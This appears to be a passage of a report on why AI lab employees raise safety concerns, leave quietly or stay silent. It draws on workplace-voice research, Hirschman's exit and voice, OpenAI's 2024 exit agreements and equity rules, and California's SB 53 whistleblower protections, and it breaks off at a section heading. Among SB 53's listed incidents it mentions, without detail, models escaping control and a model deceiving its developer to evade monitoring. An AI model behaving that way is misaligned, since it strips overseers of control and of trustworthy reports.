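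Kim, Nishino and colleagues (2024), in *What inhibits "speaking up" for patient safety among healthcare workers?*, used the same questionnaire at a large hospital in Malaysia, where 474 staff took part, a response rate of 86%. After adjusting for profession, department, age and experience, they found that the odds of speaking up frequently were 2.7 times as high for staff with managerial duties as for other staff. The sample included only 71 managers, so the true figure could plausibly be between 1.3 and 5.5.

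The managers nevertheless felt more discouraged about speaking up than their juniors, averaging 4.55 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.06. The two groups felt about equally safe. Perhaps managers spoke up because it was part of their job, and so had been ignored more often. A single survey can't show whether that is why, but it does show that people can keep raising concerns after losing much of their faith that it will help. Jan Leike's long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders may have been an example.

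### What people say they would do

Researchers sometimes describe an imaginary situation and ask people whether they would speak up. This avoids waiting for a real danger, but the answers may be a poor guide to behaviour. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran compared intentions with actions in a 2005 meta-analysis of whistleblowing research. The characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to whether people intended to blow the whistle than to whether they had done so. A study of intentions can therefore make whistleblowing look more predictable than it is.

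The Swiss survey asked respondents to imagine a colleague failing to assess a patient's risk of suicide. Respondents' rank and the harm they thought the patient might suffer both predicted how likely they said they were to speak up. But a nurse actually facing this on a ward would also have to think about the colleague standing there and the shifts they would share afterwards. The research behind MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Courage to Be Candid* found that the more courage people thought an act required, the less often it happened.

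Researchers would therefore learn more by asking AI lab staff whether they had withheld a concern in the past month than by asking whether they would report a dangerous model. Staff at almost any company would probably say they would report one.

### Which findings apply to AI labs

Many AI researchers earn far more than most of the people in these studies and could quickly find work at a rival company, so the threat of dismissal should frighten them less. But the evidence that money makes people outspoken is weak. *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* (Detert, Burris and Harrison, 2010) surveyed 439 full-time employees and found no statistical difference in how much people withheld by income, education or gender. Probably few of those employees were as well paid as a researcher at a frontier lab. Highly paid staff may also have more to lose if much of their pay is in equity.

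Fear for one's reputation and relationships probably carries over better. Training and testing a large model takes many people, and a researcher whom colleagues no longer trust may lose access to the discussions and results they need. Changing jobs may not help, because many people know each other across companies. Joshua Achiam criticised the 2024 "right to warn" letter over broken confidences between colleagues, the kind of reaction that Milliken's interviewees feared.

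The findings about managers who can't act also seem likely to apply at AI labs. According to Psych Safety, the leaders who mattered most in the research and development units Detert and Treviño studied were those running whole divisions, because they had the power to resolve the main uncertainties. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes or shares the final decision on releasing a model, so a team leader may fully agree with a researcher's concern but have no say in the outcome.

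It is less clear how the size of the danger affects whether employees speak up. Most research on voice concerns everyday matters, such as a clumsy process or an underperforming colleague. *See something, say something*, a meta-analysis by Tedone, Mesmer‐Magnus and colleagues, is more relevant. It covers 49 studies on speaking up about workplace safety and found that people do so significantly more where their leaders and colleagues support safety. But a worwho reports a workplace hazard can usually point to it. An employee who thinks that a future model might escape human control has no accident to describe and perhaps no solution to offer, so the unspoken rule about having solid data would strongly discourage them from speaking. The scale of the possible harm might instead push people to speak, and there is a hint of this in the Swiss answers about the suicidal patient. None of these studies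 tested a danger that was both enormous and uncertain.

Some unspoken rules may be weaker at AI labs than elsewhere. Detert's *What You Still Can't Say at Work*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes "deep rules" that stop employees from discussing an organisation's purpose, its power structure or its leaders' mistakes. But AI labs employ people to study the dangers of their own products, and while working at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly discussed the lack of a reliable way to align AI. An employee at such a company may feel safe talking about catastrophe but doubt that doing so will affect the next release. Similarly, Daniel Kokotajlo said that Sam Altman claimed to agree with him about safety but that little changed.

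More protection from retaliation would do little to help an employee who thinks speaking up is futile, and a good job offer from another employer makes it easier to stop trying. One of Milliken's interviewees, who worked at an internet consulting firm, described colleagues who all knew about a problem and did not raise it. "A lot of people quit," she said. "They didn't think it would make a difference."

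## When do people leave instead of speaking up?

An employee who expects no response to a concern can give up and look for another job. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, examines how people respond when a firm, a political party or a state they depend on gets worse. They can leave, or stay and complain. Hirschman was mainly interested in how being able to do one affects whether people do the other.

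### How easy exit weakens voice

Complaining takes time and works only if somebody responds, while leaving brings relief at once. Where leaving is easy, many people who might have complained leave instead. Hirschman noticed this in Nigeria, where the railways kept performing badly even though lorries competed with them for long-distance freight. The customers most bothered by the poor service, who would have complained the most, had switched to lorries. Public money covered the lost revenue, so their departure put little pressure on the railways to improve, and the railways no longer had to deal with their complaints.

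Schools can decline in the same way, because the parents who care most about quality are often the first to move their children, and those who remain put less pressure on the school. Suppose an AI lab has 200 researchers and ten of them raise most of the objections to risky releases. If those ten leave, the lab loses 5% of its researchers and most of its internal criticism. Its managers then hear fewer concerns and may conclude that safety has improved. Hirschman added that leaders may be glad when their most troublesome members have somewhere else to go.

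The possibility of leaving can also make a complaint more effective, because a manager has a reason to listen to someone valuable who might quit. The threat works only if the person could leave and losing them would hurt the organisation. Hirschman used "loyalty" to mean an attachment that stops people from leaving at the first disappointment. Loyal members stay long enough to complain and threaten to leave, so they may be the organisation's most persistent critics.

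### The OpenAI staff letter

OpenAI's staff made a threat of this kind in November 2023. On 17 November the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might resign and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman unless the directors reinstated him and stepped down. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, also signed. On 21 November OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

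The threat was credible because the letter said Microsoft had jobs for everyone, and OpenAI could hardly have continued if nearly all of its staff had left. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so the letter may not have brought him back by itself. Many of the signatories also had money at stake, since the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares.

The letter was about who should run the company, so it does not show that staff could win a dispute over a safety test the same way. A safety researcher acting alone has much less leverage, because the company can replace one person, and executives who see the researcher as an obstacle may not want a replacement.

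### Why officials resign quietly

Hirschman argued that nobody can fully exit from something that affects everyone. A customer can avoid a bad product by changing brands, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it. Hirschman thought that leaving in such cases should mean resigning in protest and opposing the policy from outside. A researcher who fears that AI will escape human control is in a similar position, because changing jobs gives no protection from that danger.

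Few of the senior American officials who doubted the Vietnam War resigned in protest. In Hirschman's account, each could believe that staying might prevent something worse, and the worse the policy became, the more necessary staying seemed. He drew on former official James Thomson's description of how the government treated its doubters. Colleagues accepted a dissenter as the one who always objected. The dissenter felt better for having spoken, and the others could discount his objections because they knew in advance what he would say. An official who would clearly never resign also lost the threat of resignation, which might have made colleagues listen.

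In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck tried to count such resignations among senior officials in the United States and Britain during the twentieth century. Shapiro (1976) gives their main figures in *Book Review*.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigning officials who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
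| Quiet resigners who later regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

Weisband and Franck concluded that American officials kept quiet because protest could end a career in government. Only 11.8% of American officials who protested publicly when they resigned later returned to government, compared with 35.8% of those who left quietly. Weisband and Franck blamed an ethic of "team play" that treated public disagreement as disloyalty. A British minister who resigns usually remains a member of Parliament, with a salary, a platform and a political base. Weisband and Franck wanted to give American officials the same security by filling the cabinet with members of Congress who would keep their seats.

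Shapiro doubted that the figures could support this conclusion. A protester might have stayed out of government because another party took power, or because the experience had put them off public office. The figures also don't measure motives. Weisband and Franck praised Harold Ickes for leaving President Truman's cabinet on principle, but Truman said that Ickes had an inflated idea of his own importance and had often "resigned" from the previous cabinet when he didn't get his way.

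Their definition of protest was also broad, covering clear public criticism under the official's own name from six months before the resignation to two years after it. James Mattis resigned as US defense secretary in late 2018 over disagreements with President Trump but, as Public Books' *Listen Closely* recounts, did not criticise him publicly until June 2020, about a year and a half later. He would still count as a protester under Weisband and Franck's definition.

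Even with these weaknesses, the contrast between the two countries is large. A plausible reason is that British ministers keep their seats in Parliament when they resign, and people can more easily explain why they left if they have a secure position afterwards. AI researchers have no such seat, but many could find well-paid work elsewhere, so their situation may be more like a British minister's than an American official's.

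### What studies of employees found

Psychologists later turned Hirschman's scheme into a theory of how dissatisfied employees behave. They added a fourth response, *neglect*, which means making less effort, arriving late or staying away. *Personality and Work Situational Predictors of Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Roberts, 2004) traces the addition to research on romantic relationships. Hirschman thought loyalty made people more likely to complain, but the psychologists used the word to mean waiting patiently for things to improve.

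*Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues, 1988) found that employees used voice more when they had been satisfied with their job and had invested a lot in it. Good alternatives elsewhere encouraged both exit and voice. This complicates the idea that easy exit weakens voice, since someone with another job to go to can also complain at less risk. *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues* (Rusbult and Lowery) used a 1979 survey of US federal employees and found the same pattern for satisfaction and investment. But researchers in this tradition count anything from a talk with a supervisor to whistleblowing as voice, and count merely thinking about quitting towards exit.

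Michael Withey and William Cooper (1989) examined whether people chose among the four responses based on what they stood to lose from each and whether it was likely to work. *Voice more and stay longer*, a study of ethical leadership, cites their work as evidence that employees are less likely to quit if they can air their concerns. An employer might conclude that inviting complaints helps keep staff.

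Whether speaking up goes with higher or lower turnover may depend on what managers can do with the complaints. McClean, Burris and Detert (2013), in *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, collected data from 136 restaurants at two points in time. They looked at whether each restaurant's managers were open to change, took part in decisions and had access to the organisation's resources. Restaurants where employees spoke up more had higher staff turnover if managers scored low on any of these, and lower turnover if managers scored high.

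Employees who speak up and see nothing change may become more frustrated than if they had kept quiet. The evidence compares restaurants rather than individual employees, so the people who spoke up were not necessarily the ones who left. If the pattern holds at AI labs, collecting concerns through team leaders who have no say over releases could lead more employees to leave.

People who plan to leave may also stop speaking up well before they go. *Quitting before leaving* (Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, 2008), a survey of 499 restaurant managers, found that those who intended to leave spoke up less. Emotional commitment to the company made no direct difference. The intention to leave also helped to explain why managers with abusive bosses, or poor relationships with their bosses, spoke up less. In this study, detachment had a stronger effect than any freedom to speak that came from having less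 to lose.

The finding may apply only partly to AI safety, because leaving a lab doesn't protect a researcher from what it builds. A restaurant manager who leaves escapes a badly run kitchen and has little reason to fix it first. For the researcher, the danger still matters after they have stopped caring about the company.

In *I feel I have no voice*, Creese, Byrne and colleagues (2021) report a national survey that asked hospital doctors in Ireland whether they would raise concerns about their working conditions. Of the 895 who answered, 227 (25%) said they would not. Of the 200 who explained why, 140 cited futility and 78 cited fear, including 18 who cited both. One junior doctor preferred to leave the job because they did "not think the system has room to change working conditions".

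Of the 227 doctors who would stay silent, 181 mentioned considering leaving Ireland or leaving medicine. Creese and colleagues don't give the same figure for doctors who would speak up, and many Irish doctors emigrate anyway, so silence may not be why they want to leave. Only 20% of the doctors contacted answered the survey.

Answers from doctors in Irish hospitals show how the structure of a profession can favour leaving over speaking up. Doctors below the rank of consultant work on six-month contracts, and one said poor conditions were tolerable for someone who would soon move on. The profession is also small. A junior doctor who complains about a consultant may later need a reference from that consultant or face them on an interview panel, so moving to another Irish hospital is only a partial escape.

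Several doctors treated danger to patients differently from problems with their working conditions. One who saw no point in complaining about working conditions said they would immediately raise a concern about a patient's care, and had done so before. AI lab staff may likewise keep quiet about workload or a poor manager but still report a dangerous test result. The survey is therefore better evidence about why people leave jobs than about why they withhold safety concerns.

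### A worked example

A small model with invented numbers shows how these pressures can combine. Suppose an employee of an AI lab thinks a planned release is dangerous and values changing the outcome at 100. The value of each option is its chance of changing the outcome times 100, minus the harm to the employee. Raising the concern internally has a 0.05 chance of changing the outcome and a harm of 2, so its value is 0.05 × 100 − 2 = 3.

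| Option | Chance | Personal cost | Value at first | Value after internal voice fails once | Value if leavers who speak also forfeit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal voice | 0.05 | 2 | **3** | −1 | −1 |
| Leaving and speaking | 0.08 | 6 | 2 | **2** | −8 |
| Public speech while employed | 0.10 | 15 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Quiet exit | 0.01 | 4 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

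At first, the employee does best by raising the concern inside. If a manager rejects it and the chance that a second attempt will work falls to 0.01, internal voice is then worth −1, and leaving and speaking becomes the best option. An employee who plans for both steps from the start can expect 3 + 0.95 × 2 = 4.9, more than any single option offers.

In the last column, an employee who criticised the company after leaving would forfeit something worth 10, such as equity, so silence becomes the best option. Any forfeiture above 2 would be enough. A failed internal attempt could have the same effect if it convinced the employee that outside pressure would not work either. If the chance that leaving and speaking would work fell from 0.08 to below 0.06, doing so would be worth less than silence even without a forfeiture.

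Quiet exit is never the best option in the table, but a good job offer can make it the best. Suppose internal voice has failed, the forfeiture applies, and another employer makes an offer worth 4 to the employee. Quiet exit rises from −3 to 1, while leaving and speaking rises only to −4. In this example, people leave without explanation when they have lost hope of being heard, have a good job offer and would lose a lot by saying why they left.

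If the same offer came before the employee had raised the concern, with no forfeiture and no time to try internal voice first, leaving and speaking would be worth 6, twice as much as internal voice. The company would then lose the employee before it had a chance to respond to the concern, which is Hirschman's point about easy exit.

The results also depend on how much the employee thinks is at stake. If changing the outcome were worth 1,000 instead of 100, public speech while employed would be worth 85, leaving and speaking 74, and internal voice 48. An employee who believed that a release might cause a catastrophe would have little reason to wait until after resigning to speak publicly. Few people at AI labs criticise their employers alone and under their own names while still working there, which suggests that they doubt it would help, or that the model leaves out something important to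 them.

This calculation leaves out conscience. If keeping quiet troubled the employee enough, silence could be worth −3 even with the forfeiture in place. Raising the concern again inside, at −1, would then be the best option despite having almost no chance of success. This could explain why some people go on objecting after they have lost faith in the process. In 1970, Hirschman treated voice purely as a burden. He later wrote that the student protests after the US invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings had reminded him that this was not always true, since some people find taking part in a protest worthwhile in itself.

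Loyalty to colleagues may keep a researcher silent to avoid breaking confidences, or lead them to speak because others can't. One Irish consultant in the survey by Creese and colleagues had raised concerns on behalf of junior doctors and nurses but would not take on the strain of raising personal ones.

The model also covers only one decision, whereas an employee who stays may influence many later ones. If that influence were worth 5, losing it would lower the payoff of leaving and speaking from 2 to −3. Much of the disagreement about whether worried employees should resign is about how much that influence is worth.

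### The argument over staying

Robert Bork defended his decision to stay in his job when his two superiors resigned over an order. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general, Elliot Richardson, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, resigned rather than carry out the order. Bork, the next in line, had also opposed the dismissal, but he fired Cox and stayed. He later told a congressional subcommittee that resigning would not have saved Cox, because the White House had already decided to remove him. Bork expected the other senior officials to follow him out if he resigned, which would have left the Justice Department "in chaos".

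Shapiro defends Bork's decision. Bork kept the prosecution team running and appointed a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, under workable rules. But Shapiro credits the resignations of Richardson and Ruckelshaus with helping to force Nixon to hand over the White House tapes and prompting the impeachment inquiry. Staying and resigning may both have been useful because different people did each. According to Bork, Richardson and Ruckelshaus had said he should stay if he fired Cox, to give the department some continuity.

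The usual version of Bork's argument at an AI lab is that a less careful person will replace anyone who resigns. Anthropic reasoned similarly about whole companies when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause development. The argument is sometimes correct, but people can use it to justify staying however bad a policy becomes, as Hirschman saw with the Vietnam officials. An employee can test it by deciding in advance what would make them resign, and by telling someone else.

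Weisband and Franck argued for resigning and speaking out because the public benefits when officials reveal what they know and start a debate, even if the policy survives and turns out to be a good one. The same argument would justify an AI researcher in speaking publicly about a disagreement that the company had considered fairly and rejected. Shapiro objected that Weisband and Franck were praising independence for its own sake, even though a person can act on sincere principles and still do serious harm.

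Leaving quietly can also be a matter of principle. Dean Acheson left Franklin Roosevelt's administration in 1933 over economic policy and did not attack it in public. As Shapiro tells it, Acheson could not carry out the policy, but did not think he had the right to cripple it with a sensational public debate. The voters had chosen Roosevelt to make such decisions and could remove him at the next election.

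This reasoning applies poorly to AI companies, because the public cannot vote out their chief executives. A researcher might still leave quietly to protect colleagues or keep dangerous technical details secret, but could not assume, as Acheson did, that the people affected by the decision would get a chance to judge it.

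## How do equity and exit contracts affect who speaks?

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. This threat acted like the forfeiture in the worked example, which made silence the best choice for someone whose internal complaint had failed. OpenAI staff often receive most of their expected pay as equity, according to Vox, so few would have considered the loss minor.

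### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the agreements on 17 May 2024 and published key documents the following week. The termination letter required departing employees to sign a general release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. A general release is a promise not to bring legal claims against an employer. This one also contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date, and employees who signed received only the equity they already owned.

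In practice the deadline could be much shorter. In two cases Piper examined, the paperwork expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review it, and a second asked for two more weeks. OpenAI resisted, and its representative told the second employee that not signing "could impact your equity".

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (Adam Scholl and others, 2024) reproduces the main clauses of OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement for departing staff. Anyone who broke it became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. Signatories also had to keep the terms secret, so they could not explain their silence. Outsiders could easily assume that hundreds of former staff had no serious complaints, and recruits had little chance of learning what they would have to sign when they left.

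One departing employee refused the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him that he could not take part in future *tender offers*, organised sales in which investors buy shares from staff. In a private company, these may be the only way to sell shares. The founding documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity gave OpenAI full discretion over who could sell, and also let it cut a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. A former employee could therefore hold $2 million in equity and never be able to sell any of it.

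### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he resigned in April 2024. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. In posts that month, he explained his worries about OpenAI but did not mention the agreement. On 11 May he described his refusal in a comment on the online forum LessWrong. He wrote that he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He could talk about the agreement because he had never accepted its secrecy clause.

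Piper's first report cited Kokotajlo's disclosure. According to AIWI, OpenAI contacted him within three hours of the report's publication. He kept his equity in the end, according to Wikipedia's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*.

Sam Altman apologised on 18 May, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then reported that Altman had signed the founding documents in April 2023, and that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a termination letter containing the 60-day condition. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read the clauses, but OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses got there without his knowledge.

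On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. CNBC, which saw the memo, reported that OpenAI would also remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former staff from existing ones. The release did not cover mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the leaver.

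Some secrecy remained even after OpenAI released people from non-disparagement clauses. One person who had worked there in 2017 received an email that lifted the clause but not the duty to keep the agreement confidential, and said nothing publicly until the company gave permission. Scholl and colleagues estimated that over 500 people might have signed, but found only five who had publicly confirmed their release. The others may also have been released but not wanted to announce it.

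It is harder to establish how much criticism the contracts prevented. William Saunders thought he might lose his equity by speaking to TIME. But Beth Barnes, who signed the release and later founded METR, which evaluates AI models, could not recall the risk of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. She had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and later legal advice suggested that OpenAI probably could not enforce the agreement. She thought signing it probably had some effect, though, mainly because she wanted labs to trust her to keep her word.

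### Control over share sales

After the memo of 23 May, OpenAI still controlled tender offers. In late May, one former employee asked whether the company would exclude anyone from them "under any circumstances" (CNBC, 2024). OpenAI changed its rules in June (CNBC, *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies*, 2024).

| | Earlier rules | Rules from June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales limit | In at least two sales, $10 million for current staff and $2 million for former staff | The same for both |
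| Order of sale | Former staff typically sold months later | Current staff have priority if there are too few buyers |
| Former staff at competitors | Excluded | Treated like other former staff |
| Forced sale at market value | At OpenAI's discretion | OpenAI promised not to enforce it |

The change extended even to founders of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic. Fortune (2024) noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark might be able to use a tender offer that December to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned.

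### What equity does before anyone leaves

Equity can affect whether employees speak up while they still work at a lab. Unvested equity gives them a reason to put off leaving and makes dismissal more expensive for them. Someone with $3 million due to vest over the next year stands to lose all of it if a dispute with a manager ends in dismissal next week. Some people accept such a loss. Jacob Coxon, for example, forfeited equity when leaving an AI lab. Under OpenAI's old documents, a dismissed employee could also lose vested equity, so speaking up was a financial risk even for people who didn't plan to leave.

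An employee who holds a lot of vested equity has a financial reason to protect the company's reputation, even after changing jobs. Barnes sold all her OpenAI shares in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. She would have given them up sooner, but OpenAI held sales only occasionally and did not let her donate the shares or give them to a colleague.

Money from selling shares can make it easier for employees to speak. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares, according to Allocations, a company that sells investment services. The average was around $11 million, and about 75 people sold the maximum of $30 million. Someone with $11 million can pay a lawyer and live without a salary for years. If money were the main obstacle, more people should have criticized the company under their own names after these sales, unless the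 sellers still had large holdings to protect.

Employees do not always sell their shares when they can. When Anthropic held a tender offer in early 2026, staff offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy, according to TenderOffer.co (2026), citing Bloomberg. They may have expected the price to rise, but keeping the shares also left more of their wealth tied to the company's future.

### Stock options and accounting fraud

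The best-known evidence that equity keeps employees quiet comes from companies that misstated their accounts. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) examined whether such companies gave ordinary employees more stock options while the misreporting was going on. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price. If that price is $10 and the share trades at $14, using the option immediately gains the employee $4. If news of a fraud then cuts the share price to $9, a shareholder still has $9, but the option-holder would gain nothing by using the option. Options give employees a particularly strong reason to want bad news to stay hidden.

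Call and colleagues studied 663 firms that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011, according to Fortune (2017). They compared these firms' option grants with those of firms that had not been accused, and with the same firms' grants in other years. The accused firms granted 14% more options during the misreporting, and their rate of granting fell by 32% once it stopped. Comparing each firm with its own record helps rule out the possibility that dishonest firms always pay more of their wages in options.

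They also found that, among the misreporting firms, those that no insider reported had granted 78% more options relative to their issued shares than those that whistleblowers exposed (an average of 2.44% versus 1.37%).

Firms did not grant the options at random, so something else may explain the pattern. A firm with a booming share price may hire more people, pay them in options and face more pressure to exaggerate its profits. Generous firms may also have fewer resentful employees. In a published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees*, Richard Sloan described the evidence as "largely circumstantial". The sample also leaves out fraud that never led to a lawsuit, where silence was most effective.

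In a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman, unrestricted stock had a negative effect on whistleblowing. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* cites this study but also sets out an argument that equity should encourage whistleblowing, because shareholders benefit in the long run if someone stops a fraud before it grows. That benefit may be too distant, or too widely shared, to outweigh an immediate fall in the value of an employee's own shares.

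These findings are only suggestive for AI labs. False financial accounts directly raise a company's share price, and exposure lowers it, so employees with options profit from silence. A warning that a future model might escape human control may not affect the price. AI labs also use large equity grants to compete for researchers, so a large grant is not a sign that managers want to buy silence. The closest parallel to false accounts would be a lab hiding a failed safety test from investors shortly before raising money.

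### What still binds a leaver

Without a non-disparagement clause, a former employee can criticise a lab using public information, but still has a duty of confidentiality. Kokotajlo refused the exit contract but was still bound by the agreement he signed on joining. Barnes thought confidentiality restrained safety criticism more than non-disparagement did. She also mentioned that labs have informal power and might make life harder for a critic's former colleagues or become less willing to collaborate on research.

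Sherwood News suggested that confidentiality agreements might have kept the 2024 "right to warn" letter's signatories from saying more. It found the accompanying New York Times article short of detail. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories may also have had few specific incidents to report, since much of their criticism was about OpenAI's direction.

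In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) support stronger protection for AI employees but warn that an overly broad law could let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor. They also note that a confidentiality agreement can deter people even if a court would refuse to enforce it, because few people want to be sued. In their view, OpenAI's retreat left the underlying law unchanged, so another lab could still write a similar contract.

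Like OpenAI, Anthropic had non-disparagement terms. They were in the standard severance agreements it offered to some departing staff. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce those already signed. AIWI reports scores from the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute's comparison of companies, for their public positions as of January 2026. Anthropic received 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that neither non-disclosure nor non-disparagement agreements can prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google received 7, and Meta and xAI received 0. A zero means that a company has published no such protection, so the score doesn't show what the company's contracts contain.

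Former OpenAI staff still depend on the company to sell their shares. OpenAI remained private in August 2026, when CTech reported on another tender offer. Under the June 2024 rules, critics have the same right to sell as other former employees, but that right comes from OpenAI's own policy.

### What changes when a lab's shares trade publicly

Anthropic staff relied on company-run sales too, until the company listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Most of them could not sell everything at once because of *lock-ups*, agreements not to sell for a set period after a listing. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026)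 reported that an earlier filing had capped the group's first-day sales at 10% of its locked-up securities. About 1.3 billion more shares, including other investors' shares, become available in four stages between 15 December and 2 February, and the rest follow over about a year.

After the lock-ups end, a former employee can sell through a broker without Anthropic's help, so exclusion from a tender offer is no longer a threat. Unvested shares will still give employees a reason to stay. Until the lock-ups end, an employee who wants to criticise the company has a reason to wait for more shares to unlock.

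Selling shares and then publishing a warning could be risky, because US law restricts trading on important information that the public doesn't have. Anthropic considered making ordinary employees sell through preset trading plans, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. These plans fix the terms of sales in advance, which would make it harder to time a sale around a warning.

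A public share price also lets everyone see whether the company's value falls after a warning. Anthropic had about 13.4 billion shares, which closed at $88.30 on 20 November, so a 1% fall would have cut the company's value by about $12 billion. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $50,000, which might not deter someone worried about a catastrophe. But thousands of other shareholders, including close colleagues, would lose money on the same day and could blame the person who spoke. They might well be wrong about the cause, since the shares had already fallen about a fifth within days of opening at $111.50.

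A general warning about AI might barely affect the share price. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors would learn more if an employee revealed that a particular safeguard had failed, so the financial pressure to keep quiet is likely to be strongest for specific warnings that outsiders could check.

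## What does the law protect, and whom?

In the United States, the law best protects private-sector employees when they report that someone has broken the law. Many AI safety concerns don't involve a broken law, because few laws set a standard for how safe a model must be. There is no single federal whistleblower law, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Federal protections for private-sector staff mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of violations. Congress has provided broader protection in a few industries. Railway workers, for example, are protected when they report hazardous conditions and don't have to show that anyone broke a rule.

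### How one concern gains or loses protection

Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that people can trick its new model into planning and carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misdescribes the test results. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee fired for reporting this to a government agency would have any legal recourse.

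California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, changes the legal protections for some employees. Suppose the company is in California and the model could carry out the attacks without human supervision.

| Who reports | What they reasonably believe | Who hears it | Protection under California's statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | An attack could kill more than 50 people | Attorney General | Yes, under SB 53 |
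| Safety evaluator | An attack could do $50 million of damage but hurt nobody | Attorney General | Probably none |
| Product engineer | An attack could kill more than 50 people | Attorney General | Probably none |
| Product engineer | The company misled the public about that risk | Attorney General | Yes, under the general whistleblower law |
| Independent contractor | Any of these | Attorney General | Probably none |
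| Any of them | Any of these | A journalist | None |

SB 53 made it unlawful for a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The engineer's report about misleading the public is therefore protected under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's older protection for people who report violations of law. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. Together, these rules turn some broken promises into violations that employees in any job can report.

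### What SB 53 requires of the employee

SB 53 adds a second protection for "covered employees", who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The statute, which the AI law archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four such incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), causing injury, death or property damage
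- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing injury or death
- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Evaluators and red-teamers should qualify. This is less clear for researchers who train models and for people in governance jobs like the one Daniel Kokotajlo held at OpenAI.

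A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the part of SB 53 that governs safety frameworks, public statements and incident reports, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

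The list of incidents determines which jobs qualify for protection. It doesn't limit what a qualifying employee may report, so that employee can report a foreseeable danger before it does any harm. Some critics have made the test sound even stricter than it is. The San Francisco Public Press reported that, outside the case of a predicted catastrophe, employees have protection only once somebody has been hurt. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also treated the list as a requirement that a concern must meet.

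The threshold is still high enough that an evaluator who expects a model to help criminals steal $200 million has no protection for reporting that danger alone. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it doesn't cover a Google or OpenAI employee's objection to lawful military use of a model. Luskin points out that lawful activity can be deadly, as the atomic bomb tests in Nevada were.

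### Who may hear the report

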